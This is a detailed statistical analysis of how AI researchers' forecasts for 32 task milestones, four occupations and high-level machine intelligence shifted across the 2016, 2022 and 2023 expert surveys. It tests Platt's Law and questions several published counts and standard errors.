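By Alexander's count, only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, so most had no earlier answer to remember. The habit would have to be common among AI researchers for a new sample to place milestones the same number of years away as the old one did.

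As support for this, he points out that small changes in wording changed the answers. In 2016, two questions about nearly the same event, one about all tasks and one about all occupations, produced forecasts of 45 and 122 years. He argues that people whose answers vary that much can't have had a settled view. Many respondents had built vision software or robot arms and may never have considered when a machine could do everything.

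In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or something like it would be developed. A third said little or very little, and 39% said a lot or a great deal. Even the second group might never have thought about when AI would play Angry Birds or assemble LEGO, so they could still have picked convenient numbers for individual tasks.

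Alexander also says that respondents in both surveys gave about three years for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for those in the middle and about 50 for the hard ones. The 2022 medians don't fit this, because the longest was 15 years and the typical answer across the 32 tasks had fallen from ten years to five. If respondents were choosing a number of years by how hard a task sounded, either the tasks had begun to sound easier or the usual number for each level of difficulty had fallen.

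### Which tasks separate habit from reasonable slippage

Under Platt's Law, the forecast date for every task would slip by six years. If a task is still undone, how far its date should reasonably slip depends on how soon people had expected it. The date should slip by a few years for a task expected within five years, but hardly move for one expected in 50, because nobody expected that task to be done by 2022.

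Putting numbers on this requires knowing how respondents expected the probability to build up over time, which their 2016 answers indicate. For 13 of the 15 tasks with a ten-year median, the median answer was five years for a 10% chance and 15 or 20 years for a 90% chance. If the chance of success were the same every year, those answers would have been about 1.5 and 33 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 4, which describes a task that needs several breakthroughs in a row, gives 4.8 and 18 years. The medians fit the gamma curve far better, although they don't describe any one person's beliefs.

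The next table leaves out the ten tasks that Levermore judged done by February 2023. Its last column assumes a shape parameter of 4 and no new information except that the task remained undone.

| 2016 median answer | Tasks | Actual median date shift | Shift under Platt's Law | Reasonable slip without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 9 | 4 years later | 6 years later | About 2 years later |
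| 10 years | 9 | 1 year later | 6 years later | About 1 year later |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 19 years earlier | 6 years later | Under half a year later |

The ten-year tasks are the best test, because the two predictions are about five years apart and no single task dominates the result. A consistent forecaster who gave one of these tasks an even chance within ten years, and then saw six years pass without success, would now expect it in a little over five years. The median answer is exactly five years for five of the nine tasks: reading aloud, all Atari games, LEGO, the fake song and the physical laws. Translating speech from subtitled films is close, at six. Only the random new game and the 5 km race stayed at ten years, and respondents given the fixed-years form had already thought those two were harder.

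Platt's Law fits the nearer tasks better. Forecasts for laundry folding went from 5.5 years to 5, telephone banking from 6 to 5, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes stayed at 5. A consistent forecaster with no other news would have cut each of these to about two years. But the history essay fell from seven years to three and Angry Birds from four to two, close to what such a forecaster would have given. As a group, the forecast dates for near tasks slipped by about twice as much as they should have, though still by less than the six years between the surveys.

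One reason may be that people use "five years" to mean "soon". Of the 13 tasks with medians below ten years in 2016, seven had medians of exactly five years in 2022. The 2016 medians for those seven ranged from three years, for poker, to eight, for recognising an object seen once. If respondents rarely go below five years, a ten-year forecast can shrink as time passes but a five-year forecast barely can. Respondents would then seem to update carefully on the tasks with longer forecasts and to follow Platt's Law on those with shorter ones.

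Neither prediction holds for the four distant tasks. The Putnam date, for example, moved from 2051 to 2027. It would have moved to 2057 if respondents had still thought the milestone was 35 years away, and stayed at about 2051 if they had learned only that AI still couldn't match the best entrants. Either the 2022 respondents knew something encouraging that the 2016 respondents hadn't known, or they were a different enough sample to judge the problem differently.

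The typical date slipped about half as far as Platt's Law predicts, as Alexander says. But that average combines tasks expected soon, whose dates slipped too far, tasks expected in about ten years, whose dates slipped about as much as they should have, and distant tasks, whose dates moved earlier.

The "no news" assumption is generous to respondents. Levermore found that AI had kept pace with the 2016 forecasts, so the overall record by early 2023 gave little reason to move dates later across the board. By his grading, which he admits is subjective, ten tasks had been done by then, compared with about nine implied by the 2016 medians. He also found that if respondents had made every wait 50% longer, their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, would have worsened from 0.21 to about 0.27.

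### The journal paper's 18 tasks

These figures use median answers. The journal paper's comparison with 2016, in which 15 dates moved later and three moved earlier, appears to use aggregate forecasts. Grace and colleagues refer there to "the 18 tasks asked in 2016", which is misleading because respondents that year forecast all 32 tasks.

The 18 tasks most likely come from the original paper's main chart, because Grace and colleagues mark exactly 18 tasks in an appendix as appearing in it. If so, the choice didn't depend on how the forecasts moved, since they chose tasks for the chart by how easily a short label could describe them.

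The median answers make it possible to check whether the missing 14 tasks would have changed the result. They wouldn't have changed it much:

| | The 18 tasks in the chart | The other 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved later | 15 | 12 |
| Moved earlier | 3 | 2 |
| Median date shift | 3.5 years later | 2.5 years later |
| Mean date shift | 0.5 years earlier | 2.7 years later |

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks moved later. The mean date still moved half a year earlier, because the chart includes the theorem, Putnam and bestseller tasks, whose forecasts moved earlier by enough to outweigh the rest. A reader given only the mean could conclude that researchers had become slightly more optimistic.

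Those are also the only three of the 18 with earlier median answers, so the two methods of summarising the answers show the same direction of shift for all 18 tasks, though often a different size. They are almost certainly the three that Grace and colleagues count in the journal paper. In 2016, the aggregate forecasts were about 2059 for theorems, 2050 for the Putnam and 2049 for the bestseller. The 2023 forecast for theorems was about 2045. The journal paper plots both the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for the Putnam and the bestseller on a scale marked from 2025 to 2035.

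### Occupations

Forecast dates also moved later for three of the four occupations and earlier for the fourth, AI researcher. In 2016, the aggregate forecasts gave an even chance that AI could replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Grace and colleagues found later dates for all three in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

A long horizon in 2016 was not enough to make a forecast move earlier. AI researcher had the longest median forecast of the four occupations that year, at 50 years, and seems to fit the pattern for tasks. But the median for surgeon was 30 years, the same as for writing a bestseller, and its date moved later.

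These four forecasts are easier to compare with each other than the task forecasts are, because everyone who saw this part of the survey was asked about all four occupations, while each task went to a different random group. If the 2022 sample had simply contained more people who expected slow progress, all four dates should have moved later. The date for AI researchers moved earlier, which suggests that respondents saw something different about that job, though the forecasts don't show what it was.

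The same people then forecast when machines could do every occupation. That date moved from 2138 to 2164, so the horizon grew from 122 years to 142. The 26-year shift was much larger than the six years expected under Platt's Law, but only 97 people had answered in 2016, and forecasts this distant are sensitive to a few extreme answers.

The date for a 10% chance of full automation moved later as well, from 2036 to 2050. The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2025 to 2029, even though its 50% date moved one year earlier. Some of that delay was to be expected, because respondents in 2016 had given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and six of those years had passed without it by the next survey.

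## What moved between 2022 and 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the aggregate forecast date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues report that the dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average, but the shifts varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

Forecast dates moved one year earlier on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about 1.2 years apart. The average horizon, meaning the number of years from the survey to the forecast date, must therefore have shrunk by about 2.2 years. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical median answer shrank by only three years in six. Horizons were therefore shrinking by about half a year per year before 2022 and by almost two years per year afterwards, though the comparison is rough because the two figures summarise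 the answers differently.

The forecast for writing a bestseller moved at least six years earlier, which is about a fifth of the net shift across all 32 tasks. AI Impacts reports that the expected time until AI could write one fell by more than half, bringing the forecast to about 2030. That was seven years away at the time of the 2023 survey, so the 2022 forecast must have been more than 14 years away, in 2036 or later. Without the bestseller, the average shift would be 0.8 years or less.

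### How far each task moved

Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 and 2023 forecast dates on a chart but print only a few of them as numbers. The chart ranks the milestones by how far their aggregate forecasts dropped. An appendix gives the change in the 50% answers on the fixed-probabilities form, excluding the most extreme answers. Excluding them helps because the organisers treated "never" differently in 2022, replacing it with the largest number anyone else had given instead of 100 million years.

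The table below combines ranks from the chart, which reflect everyone's answers, with horizon shifts from the appendix, which reflect answers from about half of the respondents. The date shifts are the horizon shifts adjusted for the 1.2 years between the surveys.

| Rank | Task | Horizon shift (years) | Date shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a bestseller | 6.1 shorter | 4.9 earlier |
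| 2 | Translate a newly discovered language | 2.5 shorter | 1.3 earlier |
| 3 | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2.9 shorter | 1.7 earlier |
| 4 | Write simple Python code | 2.5 shorter | 1.3 earlier |
| 5 | Answer questions with no settled answer | 5.0 shorter | 3.8 earlier |
| 6 | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2.3 shorter | 1.1 earlier |
| 7 | Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 1.8 shorter | 0.6 earlier |
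| 8 | Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 3.5 shorter | 2.3 earlier |
| 9 | Write a Top 40 song | 2.6 shorter | 1.4 earlier |
| 10 | Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2.7 shorter | 1.5 earlier |
| 11 | Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 2.7 shorter | 1.5 earlier |
| 12 | Answer factoid questions | 1.6 shorter | 0.4 earlier |
| 13 | Beat the best Go players after human-sized practice | 1.6 shorter | 0.4 earlier |
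| 14 | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 3.5 longer | 4.7 later |
| 15 | Recognise an object seen once | 1.2 shorter | none |
| 16 | Fake a new song by a given artist | 2.4 shorter | 1.2 earlier |
| 17 | Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2.7 shorter | 1.5 earlier |
| 18 | Handle telephone banking | 1.2 shorter | none |
| 19 | Read text aloud like a voice actor | 1.9 shorter | 0.7 earlier |
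| 20 | Play a random new computer game | 2.4 shorter | 1.2 earlier |
| 21 | Construct a video from a new angle | 1.9 shorter | 0.7 earlier |
| 22 | Sort images of unfamiliar objects | 0.2 shorter | 1.0 later |
| 23 | Write a good history essay | 1.2 shorter | none |
| 24 | Win the World Series of Poker | 1.0 shorter | 0.2 later |
| 25 | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 1.6 shorter | 0.4 earlier |
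| 26 | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 0.2 shorter | 1.0 later |
| 27 | Learn to sort very long lists | 0.9 shorter | 0.3 later |
| 28 | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 0.4 longer | 1.6 later |
| 29 | Fold laundry | 0.7 shorter | 0.5 later |
| 30 | Assemble any LEGO set | 0.4 longer | 1.6 later |
| 31 | Beat the best StarCraft II players | 0.5 longer | 1.7 later |
| – | Prove publishable theorems | 0.1 longer | 1.3 later |

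Theorem proving has no rank because Grace and colleagues plot it on a separate chart for distant milestones. For most individual tasks, the difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is small enough to be due to chance.

By this measure, 19 dates moved earlier, ten moved later and three did not change. That is close to the official count of 21 earlier and 11 later, even though this measure leaves out everyone who used the fixed-years form. The average shift is smaller, at 0.4 years earlier instead of 1.0.

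### Which tasks moved later

Grace and colleagues don't name the 11 tasks whose dates moved later, but the fixed-probabilities answers and the ranking agree on eight likely ones:

- beating the best StarCraft II players
- assembling any LEGO set
- folding laundry
- beating professional testers at all Atari games
- learning to sort very long lists
- beating the best Angry Birds players
- winning the World Series of Poker
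- sorting images of unfamiliar objects

The other three are less certain. If the chart runs strictly from the largest move earlier to the largest move later, the ten lowest-ranked tasks must all have moved later, which would add the history essay and the 20-minute Atari task to the eight. The eleventh would be either theorem proving or the new-angle video task, which is next in the ranking. Theorem proving is the better guess because its horizon didn't shrink on the fixed-probabilities form, while the video task's shrank by almost two years.

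The physical laws task doesn't fit this pattern. People on the fixed-probabilities form placed it 3.5 years further away than people on the same form had in 2022, the largest increase for any task. Yet it ranks 14th of 31 on the chart, among tasks that moved earlier. Perhaps forecasts on the fixed-years form moved earlier by enough to outweigh this increase. Or the chart may rank shifts by size regardless of direction, in which case a low rank would mean only that a task hardly moved. This second explanation is less likely because the low-ranked tasks include some with the table's largest shifts to later dates.

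For several of these tasks, an unchanged horizon is enough to explain the later date. The horizon for assembling LEGO grew only slightly, so its date moved later by a little more than the time between the surveys. The horizon for folding laundry shortened by 0.7 years, but the surveys were 1.2 years apart, so its date moved about half a year later. Respondents may have given about the same number of years as those in the earlier survey, without being more pessimistic about robots or video games.

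Some of the tasks also had little room to move earlier. According to Alexander, the 2022 median answer was three years for StarCraft and two for Angry Birds, so the Angry Birds forecast could have shortened by only about two years. Laundry, LEGO and the full set of Atari games had medians of five years, so those forecasts could have moved much earlier, but they didn't.

### The largest moves

The forecast for the bestseller task, which requires a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* list, moved furthest on both measures. The forecast date had already moved earlier between 2016 and 2022.

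Translating a newly discovered language ranks second. A machine has to translate a text from a difficult language into English "as well as a team of human experts", using only one document in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. The Putnam competition ranks third. These two tasks and the bestseller were among the four with the most distant forecasts in 2016. The forecast for the fourth, theorem proving, came no closer in 2023.

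Python code is fourth, although in 2022 it was already one of the tasks expected soonest, with a median of three years. The task is to write short, readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, given a description of what counts as a sorted list and a few examples. By 2023 it had the earliest forecast date of all 39 tasks.

Answering questions with no settled answer ranks fifth but has the second-largest drop on the fixed-probabilities form. Examples include "What causes the demographic transition?" and "Is the thylacine extinct?" The median forecast for this task was ten years in both 2016 and 2022, then fell to five years in 2023.

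More generally, the tasks that researchers had considered distant in 2022 came closer by more than the near ones did. This table groups them by their 2022 median answers and averages the horizon shifts from the appendix:

| 2022 median answer | Tasks | Average horizon shift | Average date shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 22 | 1.1 years shorter | 0.1 years later |
| 6 to 9 years | 3 | 2.4 years shorter | 1.2 years earlier |
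| 10 years | 6 | 3.5 years shorter | 2.3 years earlier |
| 15 years (theorems) | 1 | 0.1 years longer | 1.3 years later |

For the 22 nearest tasks, horizons shrank by almost exactly the time that had passed, so on average the forecast dates barely changed. Nearly all the movement towards earlier dates came from the nine tasks with medians between six and ten years. The Putnam competition, with a 2022 median of five years, was an exception among the nearer tasks, as its forecast date moved 1.7 years earlier.

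Forecasts for the distant tasks had also moved earlier between 2016 and 2022. Part of this pattern could again be chance, since a task that looks unusually distant in one sample will tend to look nearer in the next.

### Occupations

AI researcher had the largest shift of the four occupations. AI Impacts puts the new forecast date a quarter of a century earlier than the one from 2022. Surgeon and retail salesperson also moved earlier, though by much less. The appendix to the journal paper gives these figures for people on the fixed-probabilities form:

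| Occupation | Horizon shift (years) | Date shift (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 21.8 shorter | 20.6 earlier |
| Surgeon | 5.9 shorter | 4.7 earlier |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 shorter | 2.3 earlier |
| Truck driver | 0.1 longer | 1.3 later |

Grace and colleagues write in the paper's text that forecasts for all four occupations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. This is probably wrong for truck driver, because respondents who answered the fixed-probabilities form gave almost the same number of years in both surveys, which puts the 2023 forecast date about a year later.

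The chart is also evidence against the statement about the occupations. Truck driver comes between laundry and LEGO, so only LEGO and StarCraft have a smaller drop. If the date for truck drivers had moved earlier, all the tasks ranked above it should have moved earlier too. At most three tasks could then have moved later (LEGO, StarCraft and theorem proving, which is on a separate chart), not 11. The statement and the count of 11 can both be true only if the chart doesn't take the direction of the shifts into account.

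Respondents also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen. On the fixed-probabilities form, the forecast time until automation of this occupation was about 32 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice in 2023, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56. Many AI researchers apparently still expected work like their own to be automated later than most other jobs, even though the forecast for their own occupation had moved earlier by more than those for the other three occupations.

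The aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, which more than reversed the delay between 2016 and 2022. The date for a 10% chance also moved earlier, from 2050 to 2037, but only to about where it had been in 2016.

The forecasts for occupations don't fit well with the forecasts for tasks. In 2023, the date for AI researcher was still later than the one for surgeon, which was later than 2053. But respondents as a group also gave AI an even chance of writing a machine learning paper of conference standard by 2042, and of doing every human task better and more cheaply (HLMI) by 2047. This doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers, because the questions about occupations and HLMI went to different people. Still, the survey's forecasts for when AI will be able to do AI research can differ by decades depending on which question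 is used.

### The three surveys side by side

Most forecasts that moved earlier in 2023 had moved later in 2022. On the fixed-probabilities form, 15 of the 32 tasks followed this pattern, including speech transcription, the Top 40 song and the two-legged race. Four moved earlier both times: the bestseller, the Putnam competition, the newly discovered language and Python code. Nine moved later both times, although the second change was tiny for poker and sorting long lists. Theorem proving moved much earlier and then slightly later, and the other three tasks moved later in 2022 and did not change in 2023.

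The next table gives the aggregate forecast dates from the 2016 and 2023 surveys and the direction of each shift between them. It omits the 2022 dates because they appear only on the chart.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | Earlier | Earlier | About 2030 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Earlier | Earlier | 2030 to 2033 |
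| Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | Earlier | Little change | 2045 |
| Beat the best Go players after human-sized practice | 2034 | Later | Earlier | 2030 to 2033 |
| Write a good history essay | 2026 | Later | Little change | 2028 or sooner |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | Later | Later | 2028 to 2030 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | Later | Probably later | About 2035 |

In the 2016 survey, the forecast for Go was about 2034. It moved later in the 2022 survey, but little more than a year afterwards respondents reversed the whole delay, with a 2023 forecast of 2033 at the latest.

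Laundry folding and truck driving are the clearest cases where the expected wait did not get shorter. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to fold laundry in 5.6 years. In 2023, they still expected it to take between five and seven years. The forecast for truck driving went from 11 years to about 12. Both results are close to what Platt's Law predicts.

The predicted date for the history essay also ended up within about two years of where it started, but the essay, unlike laundry, was getting closer. Its horizon fell from 9.6 years to five or less, as most of the expected wait had passed.

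Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the bestseller and Putnam forecasts moved about 20 years earlier. The theorem-proving forecast moved about 14 years earlier, but almost all of that change probably happened before the 2022 survey. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a bestseller 10 years before it could prove publishable theorems, and by 2023 that gap had grown to 15 years.

The forecast for retail salesperson also moved later in the 2022 survey and then earlier in the 2023 survey, but it was still later than the 2016 survey's forecast of 2031.

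### Forecast dates in 2023

In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives exact horizons for the other six. For the 33 nearer tasks, it states only a few dates but plots them all in order, which is enough to sort the tasks into groups.

| 2023 forecast | Repeated tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
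| 2028 or sooner | Python code, history essay, Angry Birds, factoid questions, poker, reading aloud, speech transcription, open-ended questions, translating text, sorting images, fake song, questions with no settled answer, StarCraft, telephone banking, subtitled films, Atari after 20 minutes | Build a website that takes payments; fine-tune a language model |
| 2028 to 2030 | New-angle video, Top 40 song, object seen once, all Atari games, sorting long lists, laundry, random new game, bestseller | None |
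| 2030 to 2033 | Newly discovered language, explaining moves, LEGO, Putnam, 5 km race, Go | Find and patch a security flaw |
| After 2033 | Physical laws (12 years, 2035); publishable theorems (22 years, 2045) | Replicate a machine learning paper (12 years, 2035); wire a house (17 years, 2040); write a machine learning paper (19 years, 2042); solve a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years, 2050) |

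Researchers forecast half of the repeated tasks for 2028 or sooner, including some whose forecast dates had moved later since 2022, such as StarCraft and Angry Birds.

Four of the six most distant 2023 forecasts are for new tasks, which have no earlier forecasts to compare with. A list of the 2023 dates can therefore make researchers look more cautious than their forecasts for the repeated tasks alone would suggest.

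Three of the new tasks involve machine learning research. Respondents expected that within about five years, AI would be able to fine-tune a language model to improve its score on a chosen benchmark, given a one-sentence description of the task. They expected AI to be able to replicate a published study after 12 years, and to carry out and write up a new study after 19. They placed another new task, finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, between seven and ten years away.

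Respondents expected house wiring to come last among the physical tasks, at least seven years after the LEGO set or the two-legged race and at least ten years after folding laundry. The task is to install the wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would get.

Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 15 years before it routinely proved publishable theorems, and about 20 years before it solved a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues incorrectly give the gap as 20 years for both.

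AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents results from a newer edition of the survey, held in 2024.

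## Changed minds, changed samples or chance

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecast dates moved one year earlier on average. Different people answered each survey, and for each task only about 45 people in 2022 and 125 in 2023 gave a year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of being achieved, so some forecasts would have moved even if no researcher had changed their mind.

Taken together, the 2023 answers show shorter expected waits than the 2022 answers. The evidence for individual tasks is much weaker. Writing a bestseller is the only task whose forecast date moved earlier by more than its margin of error.

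### An average without the extremes

In an appendix to the journal paper, Grace and colleagues use Yuen's test to compare the 50% answers from 2022 and 2023. The test compares averages after dropping the highest and lowest answers in each group, commonly a fifth at each end.

Suppose ten people answer 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 1,000 years. Their ordinary average is 106 years, almost entirely because of one person. Without the two lowest and two highest answers, the average is 6 years.

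The test then divides the difference between the two trimmed averages by a measure of how much it could vary by luck:

T = (trimmed average in 2022 − trimmed average in 2023) / √(d₁ + d₂)

For each group, d = (n − 1)s² / (h(h − 1)), where n is the number of answers, h is the number left after trimming, and s² is the variance of the full list with each dropped answer replaced by the nearest remaining one. In the example, 1 and 2 become 3, and 20 and 1,000 become 10.

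Grace and colleagues use a bootstrap version of the test, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the actual answers to see how large T gets when the two groups have the same trimmed average. The p-value is the share of draws with a T at least as extreme as the real one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

The differences in their table are horizon shifts, because the answers are numbers of years from the survey. The test checks whether the expected wait changed. Even if researchers had kept the same dates in mind, their waits would have shrunk by 1.2 years.

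Seven of the 32 tasks have p-values below 0.05, and the wait became shorter for all seven:

| Task | Horizon shift, 95% range (years) | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestseller | 2.4 to 9.7 shorter | 0.0038 | 0.0016 |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 0.8 to 4.6 shorter | 0.0072 | 0.0031 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 1.1 to 4.4 shorter | 0.0116 | 0.0047 |
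| Answer questions with no settled answer | 1.1 to 8.9 shorter | 0.0258 | 0.0063 |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 0.3 to 6.8 shorter | 0.0362 | 0.0078 |
| Construct a video from a new angle | 0.2 to 3.7 shorter | 0.0366 | 0.0094 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 0.2 to 4.3 shorter | 0.0398 | 0.0109 |

Only the bestseller's range lies entirely above 1.2 years, so only its forecast *date* moved earlier by more than the margin of error. The ranges for StarCraft, Angry Birds and the physical laws of a virtual world lie entirely below 1.2 years, so their dates moved later. For the other 28 tasks, the data fit an earlier date, a later one or no change.

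Many of these ranges are so wide that the test could easily miss a real change. The forecast wait for AI to match the best Putnam entrants fell by 2.9 years, but the range runs from 10.8 years shorter to 4.9 years longer. Researchers disagree far less about Angry Birds, so its range extends about a year either side of the estimate.

The evidence is stronger for some of the broadest milestones. At the lower ends of their ranges, the wait for HLMI fell by 7.6 years and the wait for automating AI researchers by 8.6 years, both much more than the 1.2 years between the surveys. Many more people also answered these questions than answered about any one task.

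### Thirty-two chances of a false alarm

If no expected wait had changed, each of the 32 tasks would still have a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, giving 1.6 false alarms on average. Seven tasks had p-values below 0.05. If the tests were independent, chance would produce seven or more only about once in a thousand times. Some of the seven changes are therefore probably real, but this calculation doesn't show which.

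The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 32 tasks, a p-value has to be below 0.0016. The smallest p-value, for the bestseller task, is more than twice that.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, rather than the chance of even one false alarm. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank / 32. If a p-value is below its limit, that result and all those with smaller p-values pass. None of the 32 p-values is below its limit, including the seven in the table.

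At a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, all seven pass and no others do. The seven are therefore a reasonable list of candidates, though one or two may well be flukes.

The result also depends on which tests are corrected together. Grace and colleagues' table has 39 rows, because it includes HLMI, the automation of all labour, four named occupations and the occupation that each respondent expected to be among the last automated. If the correction covers all 39, six results pass at 5%, including the bestseller and the subtitled films. Five of the six pass only because the p-value for the subtitled films, 0.0072, is just below its limit of 0.0077. Rerunning the bootstrap with new random draws could raise that p-value above the limit, and then only HLMI would pass.

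### The tasks taken together

A group of tasks can show a clear change even when no single task does. The forecast wait became shorter for 27 of the 32 tasks and longer for five. A sign test ignores the size of each change and compares this split with tosses of a fair coin. A set of 32 tosses would split 27 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about once in 9,000 tries.

The figure of one in 9,000 assumes that, if opinion hasn't changed, each of the 32 tasks is equally likely to move either way, and that the tasks move independently. The second assumption is doubtful because each respondent forecast four tasks. If the 2022 sample happened to include a few extra people like Carla, the invented sceptic, they would have lengthened the waits for many tasks at once. Because the tasks are not fully independent, the true odds are less extreme.

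On the fixed-probabilities form, the predicted wait fell by an average of 1.6 years across the 32 tasks. Combining the tasks' separate margins of error gives a margin of about 0.6 years for this average if the tasks are independent. If each person's four answers were perfectly correlated, the margin would roughly double, to 1.2 years. The average wait would still have fallen by at least 0.4 years, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

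It is harder to establish whether researchers moved their *dates* earlier. Once the 1.2 years between the surveys are subtracted, the average date on this form moved only 0.4 years earlier, which is within even the smaller margin. In the official count, which uses both forms of the question, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. In 32 flips, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

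### The published standard error

Grace and colleagues report that dates shifted an average of 1.0 year earlier across all respondents, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.18. The standard error indicates how precise the average is and normally equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. For 32 tasks, that is 2.0 / √32, or 0.35, about twice the published figure.

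| Standard error | 95% range for the average date shift |
|---|---|
| 0.18, as published | 0.6 to 1.4 years earlier |
| 0.35, from 32 tasks | 0.3 to 1.7 years earlier |

The same 0.18 appears in the preprint by Grace and colleagues, so it isn't a typing error introduced by the journal. A standard error of 0.18 would fit about 128 values, and 128 is exactly four per task. Perhaps the calculation counted each task four times by mistake. Or 0.18 may measure something different, such as how much the average would vary with another sample of respondents.

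Both ranges exclude zero, so the possible mistake doesn't overturn the finding that dates moved earlier on average. But correcting it would make the size of the move much less certain. Even the wider range is probably too narrow, because it also treats the tasks as independent.

### The new publication venues

The 2023 survey invited authors from four venues that the earlier surveys had left out. If those authors expected faster progress than the other respondents, the forecasts would have shifted to earlier dates without anyone changing their mind.

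To check this, Grace and colleagues compare the 2023 forecasts of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, with those of other respondents. For 28 of the 32 tasks, the 50% dates differ by less than half a year. For the other four, they differ by just over half a year for poker and the history essay, 1.3 years for telephone banking and 4.5 years for the full set of Atari games.

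The differences go in both directions and average about 0.1 years, so the new venues explain very little of the average one-year shift.

For the Atari task, by contrast, the gap of 4.5 years is very large, because the combined forecast was only five to seven years away. The task's date also moved later between 2022 and 2023. The new respondents could have caused that, but the table doesn't show which group gave the later date, so we can't tell whether they did.

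It is also unclear what the table compares. According to its caption, it compares the original venues with the new ones, but according to the paper's text, it compares the original venues with the full sample. People from the original venues make up 58% of the full sample, so the second comparison would understate the gap between the original and new venues by more than half. A listed difference of half a year would then mean a gap of about 1.2 years.

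Some of the differences are also surprisingly small. For proving publishable theorems, which respondents put 22 years away, the gap is 0.07 years, less than a month. Two random halves of the same sample would usually differ by more than that on such a hard question. The table is good evidence that the new venues did not have a large effect, but its exact figures should be treated with some caution.

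Other changes in the mix of respondents can also shift the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample rose by ten percentage points, the HLMI forecast would move about a year earlier even if nobody's views changed. That is far too little to explain the 13-year move in the HLMI forecast, but it is as large as the average shift for the tasks.

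### How much the 2016 answers can show

Chance is a bigger problem for comparisons with 2016, because so few people forecast each task that year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists how widely the 2016 answers varied for 20 of the tasks. Between 10 and 26 people gave a 50% year for each one.

With about 15 answers, the middle half is a rough 95% range for the median that a survey of the whole field would have found. The next table converts those ranges into forecast dates.

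| Task | 2016 answers | 2016 median | Middle half in 2016 | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove publishable theorems | 16 | 2066 | 2036 to 2066 | 2037 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 18 | 2051 | 2027 to 2081 | 2027 |
| Write a bestseller | 15 | 2046 | 2028.5 to 2066 | 2032 |
| Write simple Python code | 17 | 2026 | 2021 to 2031 | 2025 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 13 | 2026 | 2021 to 2031 | 2027 |
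| Handle telephone banking | 16 | 2022 | 2020 to 2024.5 | 2027 |
| Fold laundry | 14 | 2021.5 | 2019 to 2025 | 2027 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 20 | 2019 | 2018 to 2021 | 2027 |

The large changes are less certain than they look. The 2022 dates for theorems, the Putnam and the bestseller are 14 to 29 years earlier than the 2016 medians, but still within the 2016 range or at its edge. Researchers disagreed so much about these tasks that another group of about 15 could have given a very different median.

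The smaller changes for laundry and telephone banking are harder to attribute to chance in the 2016 sample, because respondents agreed more closely about those tasks. The 2022 survey's date for poker is also far outside the range from the 2016 survey, but that whole range had passed by the time of the 2022 survey.

### A fresh sample in 2019

A second sample can help show whether the large changes in forecasts were real. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They contacted 2,652 people and received 524 responses, of which 296 included usable forecasts. Respondents made forecasts for 18 of the tasks from the 2016 survey, and each task received about 37 answers.

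Respondents to the 2019 survey predicted when each task would be "achieved and made public", not when it would be feasible. This is a stricter condition because someone has to build the system and announce it. An earlier date in 2019 therefore means that researchers had become more optimistic, while a later date might only reflect the new wording.

Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, but they also used a new way of combining answers. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then drew a single curve using the median scale and the median shape. When they instead used the ESPAI method of averaging everyone's probabilities, only seven dates moved earlier and 11 moved later.

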